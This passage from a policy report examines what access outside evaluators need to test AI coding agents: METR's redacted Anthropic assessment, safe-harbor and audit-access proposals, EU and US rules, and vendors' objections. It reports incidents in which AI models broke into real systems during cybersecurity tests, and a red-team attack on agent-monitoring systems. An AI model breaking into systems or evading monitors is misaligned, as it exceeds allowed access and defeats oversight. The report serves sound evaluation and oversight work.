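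The results of this arrangement appeared in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers about the redactions and describe much of what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

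Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator better informed while leaving readers with less evidence to check. The October review used one document and had no redactions, but the November assessment drew on much more material that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish. Readers of the November assessment have to rely more on METR's judgment, and METR reports that both it and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

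In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't examine. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims an auditor could verify. Many claims about a coding product are easier to verify. An evaluator can define a pass rate in advance, and a vendor can let others see how the evaluator counted passes without revealing how it trained the model. Claims about an agent's motives are closer to the cases that worry Cotra.

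Access can also make an evaluator dependent on the company that grants it. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess and to hold no equity in it. METR relies on donations, but it says companies have also given it model access and tokens. Losing that access could make its future work harder even if its income didn't change. A published agreement with a fixed term would help, because the vendor couldn't easily withdraw access after a critical report.

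### Legal protection and access rules

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the same work. To keep the second promise, a company needs some way to tell researchers from attackers, such as independent review of applications or a fair appeal after a suspension.

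These promises would bind only the companies that make them. If a tester attacks Claude inside Cursor, Cursor might agree not to close the tester's account, but Anthropic's safety system could still block the requests. The tester needs permission from both companies, and perhaps from a hosting company too. Longpre and colleagues' proposal has influenced later rules, but outside testers still have no general legal right to test a commercial AI product in ways its terms forbid.

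*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. It calls for access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and internal activity, which would let auditors search for failures more efficiently and study their causes. It also calls for access to documentation, code, training details and the results of internal tests. For an editor that offers Claude, the editor's vendor could supply the harness code and routing records, but only Anthropic could supply the weights. Cursor could probably supply all three for Composer. The paper is also a proposal, though METR's work at Anthropic puts part of it into practice.

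The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties are binding. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that sign this chapter commit to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also commit to giving some evaluators free access after release and not retaliating against good-faith testing.

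The code covers models more clearly than editors. If Cursor offers an unmodified Claude model, the commitments on external evaluation belong to Anthropic, and an external evaluation could satisfy them without testing the model in Cursor. A company that modifies someone else's model can have its own duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

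Composer 2 seems to pass this test. If the Kimi base accounted for a quarter of the computing power used to train the model, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base, far more than a third. But the commitment to external evaluation would apply only if Composer 2 also counted as a model with systemic risk, and Cursor has not published the total computing power, which is needed to check this. xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, signed the safety chapter in 2025. It is unclear whether SpaceX applies the chapter's commitments to Cursor's models.

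US law offers narrower protection. Under a 2022 policy, the Justice Department tells federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy covers any product, whoever made its model, but it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or suspending their accounts. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for researchers who get around technical protections to study bias and other harmful behavior in AI systems. Existing exemptions for security research may still cover some of this work.

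According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets a company choose the evaluator and decide whether to include its products as well as its models. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set December 15, 2026, as the target date for a proposal on how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

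Evaluators can set some rules through their contracts. METR now secures the right to say whether a company made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. An evaluator could ask for the same right in an agreement with an editor vendor, even if another company made the model. But the vendor has to agree, and few evaluators have as much bargaining power as METR.

### Four levels of access

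The access a tester needs depends on the claim. The table gives four levels, from what any customer can get to records that only the vendor holds.

| Access | Claims it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product, used by hand | What customers saw during the test; how people respond to approval requests; large differences in pass rate | Small differences; hidden model switches; rare faults |
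| Headless mode with logs | Pass rate, time and measured cost for the scripted product on given dates; many forms of cheating | Instructions added on the server; hidden reasoning; whether the app behaves the same way |
| Frozen build with full transcripts | Differences between two fixed versions; which model did each step; likely causes of failures | Whether customers get the same build; how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use |
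| Vendor-side records | How often switches, faults or incidents affected customers; whether the vendor's account matches its records | Anything the vendor deleted, failed to record or missed in its search |

A higher level of access doesn't always include what the lower levels provide. An evaluator with a frozen build may know exactly what happened in every run but have no evidence about the product customers are using that week. Vendor-side records may show how often customers refused a command but not why.

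A buyer can often find out how many of 200 programming tasks an agent solves by running it in headless mode, without any special agreement. If a vendor claims that a new version is better than the last one, testing a frozen copy of each would be a much fairer check.

Evaluators need more access to support claims about rare events on the vendor's servers. Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that a product switches models without telling the user on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. The evaluator could draw 3,000 requests at random from the vendor's records and check which model answered each one. If none shows an unannounced switch, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the interface doesn't show which model replied, no number of runs on the public product can support this claim.

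The random draw matters because vendors can miss incidents in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. It noticed the omission while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in those runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding any further cases as serious.

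These were mostly records from testing and training, not customers' coding sessions, but an evaluator who asks a vendor for its records of an editor could run into the same problem. The vendor should explain how it chose the records and let the evaluator count how many it left out. A random sample from the full collection would be better than examples the vendor considers relevant.

Some findings require access to a vendor's internal systems. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A customer could not have run the same test on a public product. An editor vendor that claims to detect dangerous agent behavior on its servers could invite a similar test, with agreed limits on what the evaluator can access.

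If one company makes the editor and another makes the model, the two higher levels usually require help from both. For Claude in Cursor, Cursor can supply the harness version and the text it sent, while Anthropic holds the raw reasoning and the record of its safety checks. An evaluator could ask both companies to label each request with the same random code, so their records can be matched without using a customer's name.

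### Vendors' objections

Vendors have reasonable objections to the higher levels of access, but most of these have much less force against headless mode and basic logs.

Evaluations cost both sides money. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October 2026 that assessing a complete agent remains expensive, according to EconoTimes. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Frozen builds add to the vendor's costs because it has to keep an old model and server configuration running. A small editor company may not even control the model. But a vendor that already sells a headless mode would spend little to add the harness version and model name to its logs. It could also reduce the cost of frozen builds by limiting them to major releases and keeping each one for a few weeks.

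Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see, because evaluators can restrict who sees confidential material. METR (2026), for example, sorts this material into six levels and limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codenames.

These precautions don't remove the risk of a breach. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits, according to METR (2026). In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A vendor can reasonably require good security before it shares raw records, or let evaluators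 read them only on the vendor's own machines, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR allows. The second option might be easier for a small academic team.

User privacy is a serious concern when an evaluator wants to study customers' sessions, but it doesn't justify withholding records of the evaluator's own runs on test projects. The vendor could run the evaluator's search on customer sessions and return only counts, such as how many sessions fell back to another model. The evaluator would still need to check the search on artificial sessions with known answers, because a faulty search can miss cases. Customers who agree to share their sessions could provide a few real examples, though these examples may not be typical.

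The risk of misuse depends on what the vendor provides. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and a model with its safeguards turned off is more dangerous than the public version. An attacker might also pose as a researcher to avoid suspension. Vendors can check applicants' identities, limit how many requests they make and reserve unprotected models for tests that need them. To study ordinary bug fixes, a tester can leave the safeguards on and ask the vendor only for complete logs and a stable version.
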